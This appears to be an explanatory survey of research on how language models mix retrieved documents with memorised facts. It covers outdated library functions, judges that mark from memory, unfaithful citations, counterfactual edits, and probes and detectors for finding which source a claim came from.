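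A model could still fail when it had all the facts it needed. In coding tasks, o4-mini used every required function correctly in 77.0% of cases but passed the combined test in 40.6%. Nearly half of the programs that used the functions correctly were therefore wrong for some other reason.

The results also give a rough upper limit on how often mixing occurs. With the missing facts supplied, GPT-4.1-mini's reasoning contained every required fact for 71.5% of the linked questions, so it could have replaced a required fact with an outdated one in at most 28.5%. The real rate is probably well below that, because the 28.5% includes answers that only skipped a step. The final answer was correct for 93.7% of the questions, so at most about 6% ended in an error of any kind. For o4-mini, these upper limits are about 20% and 6%.

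Not every missing fact in TRACK is a conflict, either. The closed-book test required the model to answer even if it had to guess, so some of the supplied facts replaced a guess rather than a settled memory. In mathematics, they often replaced a failed calculation.

*MIRAGE* (2026) separates these cases. It changes a fact in the middle of a chain, for example by moving a person or organisation to another place, and the model must continue from the new fact. When the new fact conflicted with memory, models most often failed by answering from the outdated memory, whereas they made something up when the fact was entirely new. This is more direct evidence that old facts resurface partway through a chain, although the changes were artificial.

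Tighidet and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When models failed a reasoning question about a fictitious document, they gave the answer from the original Wikipedia text in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. But these documents had new names throughout, so they contained little to trigger the old answer.

The same researchers also replaced only part of each document, which left familiar names beside altered facts. Accuracy fell until they had replaced about half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as the documents became completely fictitious. This recovery suggests that familiar names lead models to recall facts that no longer fit, because accuracy should have kept falling if unfamiliar names were the only difficulty. This is an inference, since Tighidet and colleagues did not report how many of the errors in the half-altered documents repeated the original facts.

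Longer chains of reasoning give memory more chances to interfere, but length may matter less than expected. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 11 models could judge if conclusions followed from premises, some of which contradicted common knowledge (for instance, that all cats are Siamese). Across six datasets, average accuracy was 72% when the content agreed with what the models knew and 58% when it didn't. On the problems the researchers wrote themselves, adding steps to the argument did not widen this gap, but negation did, and the gap passed 30 percentage points for two forms of argument that rely on it. However, these problems don't require recalling any facts, whereas each added step in a question like the one about the prime minister's wife requires recalling another.

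### Old and new functions in one program

Mixed sources are easier to see in code, because the old and new versions of a function often have different names. Pandas, a Python library for working with tables, once had an `append` function for adding rows. Newer versions removed it in favour of `concat`. A model given the new documentation might join two tables with `concat` near the top of a program, then use `append` from memory further down. Under the current version of pandas, the program stops with an error at the `append` call.

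Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Lag Behind* with 270 real changes to Python libraries, all released after December 2023. They chose 11 models whose training data ended before that date, including GPT-4o mini and several sizes of CodeLlama. All 11 are now old. Each model had to write a short program using a changed function, given either a brief description of the change or that description and the full documentation.

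The researchers first checked whether each program used the change at all, then ran those that did. With the description alone, 74.6% of programs used the change, and 42.6% of these ran successfully. With the documentation, these figures rose to 92.9% and 66.4%.

The models had the most trouble with functions that kept their name but changed in some detail, such as their parameters (the inputs a function accepts). Even with the documentation, only 58.2% of the programs that used such a change ran. Two models did worse on these functions with the documentation than without it. CodeLlama 13B, for example, went from 44 working programs to 17, although slightly more of its programs used the change. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function create the strongest conflict, because almost everything the model has memorised about it is still correct.

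They also sorted the failures that remained after they asked the models to reason first and check their own code. Of 2,970 programs, 195 did not use the change, and 16.4% of these used only the old function. Another 781 used the change but did not run, 26.6% of them because of wrong parameters.

The scheme has a category for programs that mix old and new usage, but only among the 195 that supposedly did not use the change. A program that mixes both does use the change, so it should have passed that first test. Most mixed programs are therefore probably among the other 781, where a new function with an old parameter would count as "wrong parameters", along with parameters that the model invented.

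Libraries often keep an old function working for a while after advising against its use, so a program that calls it runs normally, with no crash to alert the programmer. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) measured this on tasks that had both a current function and an outdated one that still worked. It scored each program twice, once accepting either function and once accepting only the current one. When models had retrieved documentation for the right version, the scores differed by 3.66 percentage points, the smallest gap of any method tested. So even with the right documentation, a few programs passed only because the old function hadn't yet been removed.

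None of these studies reports how often an answer mixes its sources under a real conflict. Tao and colleagues labelled every claim, but their documents agreed with memory. TRACK and the code study use real updates, but their published failure categories don't separate an outdated fact from a skipped or invented one. Such mixing probably happens, though TRACK's ceiling suggests that it rarely makes the answer to a short factual question wrong when a capable model is given the right facts. How often it happens in long answers is unknown.

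### When the answer needs both sources

A model often needs to use memory alongside a document. The bookseller's best answer combines the new opening date with the remembered four-week rule, and a model can't answer the question about the prime minister's wife from a document that only names the prime minister. Memory also helps a model understand what it reads. In the study by Tighidet and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of questions correctly about the real documents and 92.3% about the fictitious ones, although both sets contained the information it needed.

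We can tell harmful mixing from useful mixing by asking whether the remembered claim would still hold if the document were true. The four-week rule still holds after the fair is postponed, but the 17 May deadline does not, because it was worked out from the old date. The model therefore has to discard the remembered deadline while keeping the closely related rule.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied this skill with hypothetical questions, such as which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still recall that the tower is in Paris. A model that answers "France" has ignored the premise. If the premise were instead that New York is in Canada, "France" would be right, and a model that answered "Canada" would be relying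 on the premise too much.

Their main experiment used yes-or-no questions about causes, so guessing would score 50%. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 with reasoning, and a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on 160 hypothetical examples.

| What the premise does | Example | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Effect of fine-tuning GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats what the model knows | Rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% | Still high |
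| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Close to 50% | Slightly better |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 | Better |

The results for contradictory premises may be less bad than they look. The question was whether one thing "logically" causes another, and the standard prompt invited the model to extrapolate beyond the context. A model could reasonably reject the absurd premise that rain makes deserts expand, and so answer that rain doesn't help cacti that way. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show whether the model rejected the premise or accepted it and failed at the next step.

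To see what fine-tuning does, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts. The models learned every fact and became able to combine two facts in ways they had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned them on hypothetical questions. The premise changed the first fact in the chain in a third of the questions, changed the second in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

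The models quickly learned the shortcut of repeating the name in the premise. This gives the right answer whenever the premise changes the second fact, as in the Eiffel Tower question. But the models never did well when the premise was irrelevant and they only had to combine two facts they had already learned. Fine-tuning had taught them to use the premise but not when to ignore it, which made them worse at using facts that were still correct. The effect was milder in Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on questions with irrelevant premises fell after fine-tuning.

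Fine-tuning on any new task can make a model forget what it learned earlier. To check for this, the researchers also fine-tuned the small models to write out the intermediate fact before the answer, with no hypothetical premise. Accuracy on that task reached 100%, so the damage seems to come from learning to override memory rather than from fine-tuning itself. When the researchers mixed hypothetical questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three groups, and it rose faster when a special token marked those questions as hypothetical.

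## Testing whether a cited claim came from the document

An answer contains no record of where each claim came from. To count answers that mix retrieved and memorised claims, or to warn a reader about one, someone has to infer each claim's source from the answer and the documents. The usual tests only check whether the documents support the claim, which is easier.

### Checking claims for support

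A support check splits an answer into separate claims and compares each one with the documents. The checker can be a person, a small entailment model, or a large language model acting as a judge. RAGTruth, a 2024 collection of answers, has labels for individual spans of text, so a wrong date can be marked without marking the rest of its sentence.

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind (2024), grades each reply as a whole. The model receives a long document and a request, and writes a long reply. In the original version, three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) first rejected replies that did not fulfil the request. They then passed a reply only if the document supported all of it. Google DeepMind chose judges from three companies because a judge may favour replies from its own model family.

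*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a second version with better judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

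One unsupported claim is enough to fail a reply, so a score of 74% can occur when far fewer than a quarter of the claims lack support. If a reply makes ten claims and each independently has a 97% chance of support, the reply passes with probability $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$. Other replies fail only because they did not do what the user asked.

The same suite includes a closed-book test, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on FACTS Grounding, so a model that remembers more facts is not necessarily better at keeping to a document.

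A support check works well on the mixed answer to the bookseller because it flags the 17 May deadline, which caused the harm. It would also flag the four-week rule, although that rule is true and useful.

The check only compares two texts, though, so it can't show where a claim came from. A claim the model recalled passes as easily as one it copied, as with the 14 June date and the old web page.

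### Judges that mark from memory

Even for testing whether the document supports a claim, the check works only if the judge bases its verdict on the text it receives. Based on 50 replies, Sun and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o did not always do this. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judge models for this problem on four sets of questions.

Each question had an original reference answer and a false replacement. On a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, Gianluigi Buffon was replaced with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. Each question also had two full-sentence replies, one for each reference. The judge marked both replies against the original reference and then against the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would score 100% both times, because it only has to check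 whether the reply and the reference give the same name.

The next table shows the percentage of correct marks, first with the original reference and then with the replacement. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Judge | SciQ, random replacement | SciQ, plausible replacement | PopQA, random replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 | 99.2 → 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 | 98.0 → 70.9 |
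| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 | 99.5 → 86.5 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 | 99.7 → 97.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 99.7 → 99.3 |

The most common error was rejecting a reply that matched the replacement. A judge that rejected every reply would still score 50%, because half the replies contradicted the reference they were marked against. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted some replies that contradicted the reference.

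Lee and colleagues then used the judge's own wrong answer as the replacement. The drop almost disappeared, which shows that the judges could do the task when the reference matched their own answer. The drop was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, presumably because models memorise stable facts more firmly.

Instructions helped only a little. With random replacements on SciQ, a more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning did help with plausible replacements, cutting the drop on PopQA from 10.9 to 2.3 points.

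The paper concludes that even strong judges are unreliable, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, so the problem may be small in newer judges. The test also used deliberately false replacements and short reference answers, whereas a support check uses long passages.

An older judge could still misjudge answers when the document contradicts what it has memorised. If it learned the same outdated facts as the model whose answer it is marking, it might accept the 17 May deadline because it memorised that date, and reject 20 September even though the notice gives it. GPT-4o, which had some of the largest drops, was one of the three original judges for FACTS Grounding.

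### Citations that follow matching words

A citation seems to be better evidence that a claim came from a document than the fact that the document supports the claim, because the model itself attached the citation. Wallat and colleagues tested how carefully Command R+ attaches citations. The company Cohere trained this 104-billion-parameter model to answer from documents with citations. In Cohere's recommended procedure, the model predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and only then writes one with them.

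The researchers collected answers to Natural Questions and picked out the phrases that carried citations, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added each phrase to the end of another document that gave no evidence for it, and asked the question again. The model repeated the earlier statement in 63% to 70% of cases, and the researchers counted how often it now cited the document with the added phrase.

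| Where the researchers added the phrase | Citations to that document |
| --- | --- |
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. This figure and the other two come from documents that the researchers had altered to attract a false citation, so they don't measure the rate in ordinary use. The results also don't show that the answers came from memory. The document that originally supported the phrase could still be in the input, so the model may have read the fact there and then cited a second document that contained the same words. But the experiment is good evidence that the model places citations partly by matching words.

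van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for this matching inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model a one-sentence document and a question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?" The instructions were to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. Each question also had a second run, in which the document was an unrelated sentence of the same form.

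After the answer, the model could write either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. The researchers measured the model's preference for citing as the bracket's score minus the full stop's score. They then copied one internal state at a time from one run into the other and measured how much of that preference each copied state transferred.

In the early layers, the model added information to the word "Uganda" in the document and passed it to the same word in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the state at that one word between them was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state therefore seems to record that the document mentions this name. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring any single head typically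 brought back only 10% to 30%.

The state at the answer ("Kampala") was not among the most important. We might expect that state to matter a great deal if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there. Farahani and Johansson saw something similar in ATLAS, which copied "Milan" from a sentence that merely mentioned Sweden.

Adjusting the strength of the model's components also changed its citations directly. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right. Reducing a related group of components to 0.6 of their strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. However, on questions that need several documents, amplifying the citing components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so these components do more than place citations.

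van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run alongside answering as a separate process. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. In their main experiment, the document that mentioned Uganda was also the one that named its capital. A document that mentions Uganda without naming the capital would have been a sharper test of whether the model responds to the name alone. And this is one small model reading one sentence at a time.

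### Changing a value and asking again

To find out whether a document produced a claim, researchers can change the document and see if the claim changes with it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this for six open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Their method is a form of counterfactual substitution, which means replacing a fact in the documents with a false one:

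1. Ask a question with five retrieved passages and record the answer with its citations.
2. Find a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the question if the number also appears in the question itself.
3. Replace the number everywhere in the passages, including their titles. By default, a date moves by 18 to 40 years.
4. Ask again, and see which number the model gives.

If the model gives the new number, the claim came from the context. If it repeats the original, the claim counts as coming from memory, because the original no longer appears in the input. The researchers dropped cases where the answer contained neither number.

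Asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave the film's true year, 1977, but cited three passages that had been edited to date it to 1952. Asked about the Seljuk Empire, it wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages that had been edited to give 1866. In other cases it followed the edit. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, it wrote that Apple released the phone on 29 June 1967, which is wrong but matches the year in the passages it cited.

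The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need longer answers. The table shows the share of decided claims that came from memory and how often each kind of claim had a citation.

| Model | Decided claims | From memory | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
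| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often did not use the citation format at all. The other four cited remembered claims about as often as claims from the passages, so a reader can infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it has a citation. These four models were able to cite correctly. When a claim came from the passages, the cited passage contained the number in 86% to 99.5% of cases.

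The rate rose with size within the Qwen family, which fits Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that larger models rely somewhat more on memory. Most of the evidence for the rise comes from the smallest and largest models, since the 3B and 7B versions have nearly the same rate. Llama, with 8 billion parameters, had a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so the model family matters too. Extending the trend to today's largest models would be risky, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always followed a lone false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's tests.

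### A number left in the title

The first version of the experiment gave much higher rates. It replaced numbers in the text of each passage but not in the titles, so a passage could still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text gave the year as 2029. A model that wrote 2016 might have read it in the title, but the method counted the claim as remembered.

Abbas and colleagues found the mistake when people checked the labels without seeing them. The checkers disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and the titles explained 15 of these disagreements. Between 31% and 95% of the claims first labelled as memory, depending on the condition, turned out to have the true number still visible in a title or in the question. The table compares the corrected rates with the first ones and includes two other question sets:

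| Model | Questions | Corrected rate | First rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASQA | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ASQA | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ASQA | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ELI5 | 4.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | QAMPARI | 2.4% | 16.2% |

The last two corrected rates come from only four and three remembered claims. ELI5 asks for long explanations and QAMPARI asks for lists, and few of those answers contain a number that the method can change.

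The name swaps by Longpre and colleagues could also miss titles, so some answers they counted as memorised may have come from the document.

### Models that object to the edit

The method is designed for answers that give one number or the other, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen often gave the planted number and then questioned it. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it answered 2029, the year in the edited passages, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and that the information it had received might contain an error.

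An answer counted as an objection only if it contained both the planted and the true number and questioned the source. The 14B model objected in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. Llama objected five times, the 7B Qwen once and the smaller ones never. About four fifths of the objections involved an ordinary year that was wrong only in light of what the model remembered, rather than an impossible future date.

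For a reader, such an answer is nearly as good as the best of the five bookseller outcomes, which reports both dates and flags the disagreement. The study counts the answer as coming from the context because the model asserted the planted number. Without these cases, the 14B model's rate of remembered claims would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

Three people who had not worked on the study later judged 120 of the 14B model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label for about 83% of them. Most of the disagreements were over answers that followed the passage while objecting to it. The judges attributed these answers to memory, which was partly right, but a single label can't describe an answer that takes the planted date from the passage and the objection from memory.

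### Resisting an edit and relying on memory

The rates also depend on how much the researchers changed the number. The next table shows the share of claims labelled as coming from memory for three sizes of change.

| Change to a date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

If a passage is edited to say that the iPhone came out two centuries too early, a model has good reason to distrust it. If the model then gives the right year, the method labels the claim as memory, even though the model may have taken the year from the original, correct passage. The edit can therefore cause the reliance on memory that it is meant to reveal. ClashEval also found that models are less likely to adopt a document's value the further it is from the answer they would give without the document.

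Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest edits come closest to measuring provenance, because the model has little reason to reject a date that is only a few years off. The rates of 4.6% and 8.5% are therefore probably better estimates than the more prominent 8.2% and 13.3%.

The 7B model's rate also rose with worked examples in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four, the most tested. Changing the number of passages from one to ten made no clear difference. Between 19% and 24% of records gave no usable result. The method doesn't test claims without a number, and names, causes and descriptions may behave differently.

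### Detecting remembered claims without asking again

Asking again requires generating a new answer for every claim, so a test that takes less compute would be useful. Abbas and colleagues used their labels to compare ten methods, some existing and some new, on the same claims. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen remembered claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the context. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

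| Method | What it compares | Mean AUROC | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment check | The claim with the passages | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |
| Deleting one passage | The claim's probability with and without that passage | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Sentence contrast | The whole sentence's probability with and without any passages | 0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Token contrast | The model's uncertainty at the disputed number, with and without any passages | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |

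The entailment check uses a small model to estimate the probability that a passage entails the claim. The researchers took the highest probability across all the passages and treated a low value as a sign that the claim came from the language model's memory. Three other entailment models did not perform meaningfully better.

They argue that remembered claims pass because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That would explain a failure on ordinary answers, but in this test the checker read edited passages that no longer agreed with the remembered claims. For the 7B Qwen, the cited passage contained the claim's number for none of the 35 remembered claims, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the context. A plain text search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model instead gave the remembered claims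 a higher average score (0.33 against 0.21).

The 0.51 is therefore evidence that these small checkers fail to detect a changed number. The original passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977, so even a perfect checker using them could not distinguish a remembered 1977 from a copied one.

Deletion methods remove part of the context and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. For passage $j$, the effect on a claim $y$ is

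$$\log p(y \mid d, q) - \log p(y \mid d_{-j}, q),$$

where $d_{-j}$ is the set of passages without passage $j$. A small drop suggests that the model did not need the passage. But if three passages give the same date, removing one leaves two, and the drop is small even for a claim that the model copied. Deletion also takes away a reason for the right answer without putting forward a rival one, so the model never has to choose between the passages and its memory.

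ContextCite, a well-known method of this kind, deletes many random combinations of parts instead of one part at a time, and records the answer's probability after each deletion. It then fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which parts were present, and each part's weight in the formula is its score. With 64 random deletions per claim, ContextCite reached an AUROC of 0.507 on the 7B Qwen, which is no better than guessing. However, it was designed for a different task, finding which parts of the context influence an answer.

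The token contrast looks only at the position of the disputed number. There, the model has a probability $p(v)$ for every possible next token $v$, and its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v).$$

The score is the change in entropy $H$ when the passages are removed. If the model hasn't memorised a film's release year and, without passages, assigns equal probability to ten years, its entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. A passage that gives the year reduces the entropy almost to zero, so the change is large. If the model already assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right year and 0.1 to one other year, the entropy without passages is only about 0.33. The passage can't reduce it by much, so a small change is a sign of memory.

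Averaging over the sentence weakens this signal because most of its dozen or so tokens have nothing to do with the date. Another measure of the same contrast, which compares the two full sets of probabilities at that token, also averaged 0.79. Uncertainty measured only with the passages present was useless for five of the six models, because once a passage has supplied the date, the model gives it a high probability either way.

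In practice, the disputed number is not identified in advance. When the detector checked every number in an answer and used the most suspicious one, its AUROC on the 7B Qwen fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The method also needs the model's token probabilities with and without the passages, which many commercial models do not provide.

### What the model knew and what it used

The token contrast shows whether the passages added information the model hadn't memorised. A model can take a date from the passages even when it has also memorised it, and the contrast can't detect this.

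For the 7B Qwen, the researchers divided the claims by whether the model could produce the number without any passages. Of the 220 claims where it could, 29 came from memory, compared with 6 of the 205 where it could not. The model was therefore more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it could produce the number without passages, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of those 220 cases.

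The detector appears to work because it is fairly good at separating facts the model knows from facts it doesn't, and most claims the model makes from memory are about facts it knows. Among known facts alone, the detector's AUROC falls to 0.651. Detection is most needed for these facts, since a model can hardly answer from memory when it doesn't know the fact.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They controlled what the models knew by fine-tuning them on one collection of cybersecurity texts and holding back another. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they assembled a document from three pieces of the first collection and three of the second, in random order. If a method can separate the two sources, its scores should show which pieces the model had also learned.

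One study tested ContextCite and three other attribution methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models. It added a rule that if a relevant piece of context had little effect on the answer, the model probably already had that information in memory. No method labelled the pieces noticeably better than guessing, which would get half of them right, and the best method got 52% right.

Fine-tuning did change the scores. The researchers ranked the pieces by importance before and after fine-tuning, and the two rankings agreed at only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. For the three methods based on the answer's probability, scores tended to fall once the model had learned the material. A low score can therefore mean either that a piece is irrelevant or that it is relevant but the model had already memorised its contents. In one of the paper's examples, a page correctly states that `append`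 works in an older version of pandas. The page supports the answer, but removing it changes little because the model has memorised the function.

Trinh and colleagues treat this instability as a fault, on the grounds that the page supports the answer equally well in both cases. But the fall may be correct if the goal is to trace where an answer came from. If the fine-tuned model answers from memory, the page contributes less to the answer than it did before fine-tuning.

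Their labels also differ from those in *Cited but Unused*. They record whether a piece was in the fine-tuning data, not whether the model used its memory of that piece to answer. A model that had learned a piece could still have read it from the document, and the models might have met some of the held-back texts in their original training. The near-chance result therefore partly reflects these labels. Still, both studies find that removing text from the context is a poor way to tell the two sources apart, and both suggest this is because deleting a passage leaves whatever the model has memorised in place.

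### When a warning is worth giving

Even an imperfect detector might be useful if it put a warning beside the most suspicious claims. Whether it helps depends on its precision, meaning the share of its warnings that are correct, and on the cost of each kind of error. Abbas and colleagues set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the cost of missing a remembered claim at $c$. A correct warning then saves $c$, and a false one costs 1. With precision $P$, the average gain per warning is

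$$Pc - (1 - P) = P(1 + c) - 1,$$

which is positive only if

$$P > \frac{1}{1 + c}.$$

If both errors are equally harmful, more than half of the warnings must be correct for them to help readers. The highest precision was 0.45, for the 14B Qwen. At that rate, a hundred warnings would correct 45 claims and cast doubt on 55 sound ones, leaving readers worse off. Precision was even lower on the other models, mainly because remembered claims are rare and even a good ranking puts many ordinary claims near the top.

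Equal costs are a harsh assumption, however, because a false alarm only makes the reader check a sound citation. With a precision of 0.45, a warning is worthwhile once a miss costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. Setting $c$ to 3 lowers the threshold to 0.25. At that setting, warnings reduced the total cost by 32% for the 14B Qwen, 7% for the 1.5B version and 3% for Llama, but did not reduce it for the other three models. The largest reduction was 46%, also for the 14B model, with $c$ at 5 and warnings on 35% of the claims.

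A simpler policy would be to warn about every claim that the 7B Qwen could also make without passages. Only 29 of the 220 warnings would be right, a precision of 0.13, because the model can know a claim without using that knowledge in its answer. The policy would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

The study is therefore right that the detector is not yet good enough to act on when its two kinds of error are equally harmful, and, for most of the models, when one kind is moderately more harmful than the other. This conclusion applies to detectors that use the model's output probabilities. The study did not test detectors that read the model's internal states, which may contain information the probabilities lack.

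Changing the document and asking again is still the most direct test of a single important claim, and it works even when a company reveals only the model's answers. The bookseller's assistant could change the opening date in the notice from 20 September to 11 October and ask about stalls again. A deadline the model worked out from the notice and the four-week rule would move from 23 August to 13 September. A deadline that stayed at 17 May would almost certainly have come from memory.

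## Reading the source from internal states and asking the model

Besides editing documents and comparing output probabilities, researchers can find the source of a claim by training a detector on the model's internal vectors or by asking the model where its answer came from.

### What a linear probe can show

The usual detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes an internal vector and outputs a probability. If $h$ is the vector at some token and layer, the probe computes

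$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the number $b$ until $p$ is high for examples with one label, such as "memory", and low for examples with the other. The language model stays the same. In effect, the probe measures how far $h$ lies along a single direction.

Researchers keep probes this simple so that they detect what a vector already encodes instead of learning to solve the task, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains. But a vector can encode information that the model never uses in its answer, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cautions about its own probes. For example, a vector might encode that the old web page contains 14 June even though the model recalled the date from training.

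### Training on answers with only one possible source

To train a probe, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Earlier work took them from conflicts. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such a probe may learn how a model resolves conflicts instead of where its answers come from. They built a dataset called AttriWiki, in which each answer has only one possible source:

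1. Software picks up to three names from a Wikipedia passage and tests in three ways whether the model can recall each one unaided.
2. If the model recalls a name in any of the tests, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model can only get it from memory.
3. If the model never recalls the name, it stays in the passage and GPT-4o mini removes a different one. The model then has to get the name from the passage.
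4. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "The [description] is called", for the model to complete.

This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The main probe used a weighted average of the vectors from all layers. Its score was the macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of that label's examples that the probe finds. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

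The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Some of this may come from the subject matter, because classifiers given only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.68. Memorised facts tend to come with different vocabulary, such as countries and nationalities.

Without further training, the probe was also right for 92% to over 99% of answers on two other question sets. But a detector that only checked whether there was a passage would have been right every time, because every question in one set came with a passage containing the answer and no question in the other had a passage. A better test paired facts the models knew with unrelated passages. The probe classified 92% of those answers as coming from memory, so it detects more than the presence of a passage.

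### When both sources could have supplied the answer

In AttriWiki, a name that appears in the passage is always one the model took from there. The probe could therefore have learned to detect whether the name appears in the passage, rather than whether the model took it from the passage. The two can differ only when both the passage and the model's memory are available as sources, and Brink and colleagues tested three such cases.

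| Case | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The answer appears in a passage about something else | 72.4% correct (Llama) |
| The model knows the answer and the passage states it | 87.1% attributed to the passage |
| The passage contradicts what the model knows | Macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |

The first result suggests that the probe partly detects whether the answer's words occur in the passage. (A small neural network did much worse than the linear probe here, at 54.1%.) But some of these apparent errors may be correct, because a model can copy a name from a passage that doesn't support it, as ATLAS did with "Milan".

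Brink and colleagues interpret the second result as a preference for the passage when either source could supply the answer. This interpretation assumes the probe is right, and nothing else in the experiment shows where those answers came from.

The third result is the best evidence that the probe detects which source the model used. Every prompt contained a false answer, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the passage contained one. It also beat an earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues, which was trained on conflicts and scored 0.64 to 0.76. But the new probe's performance varied by subject. On Mistral, it scored 0.84 on geography but 0.37 on companies, which AttriWiki hardly covers.

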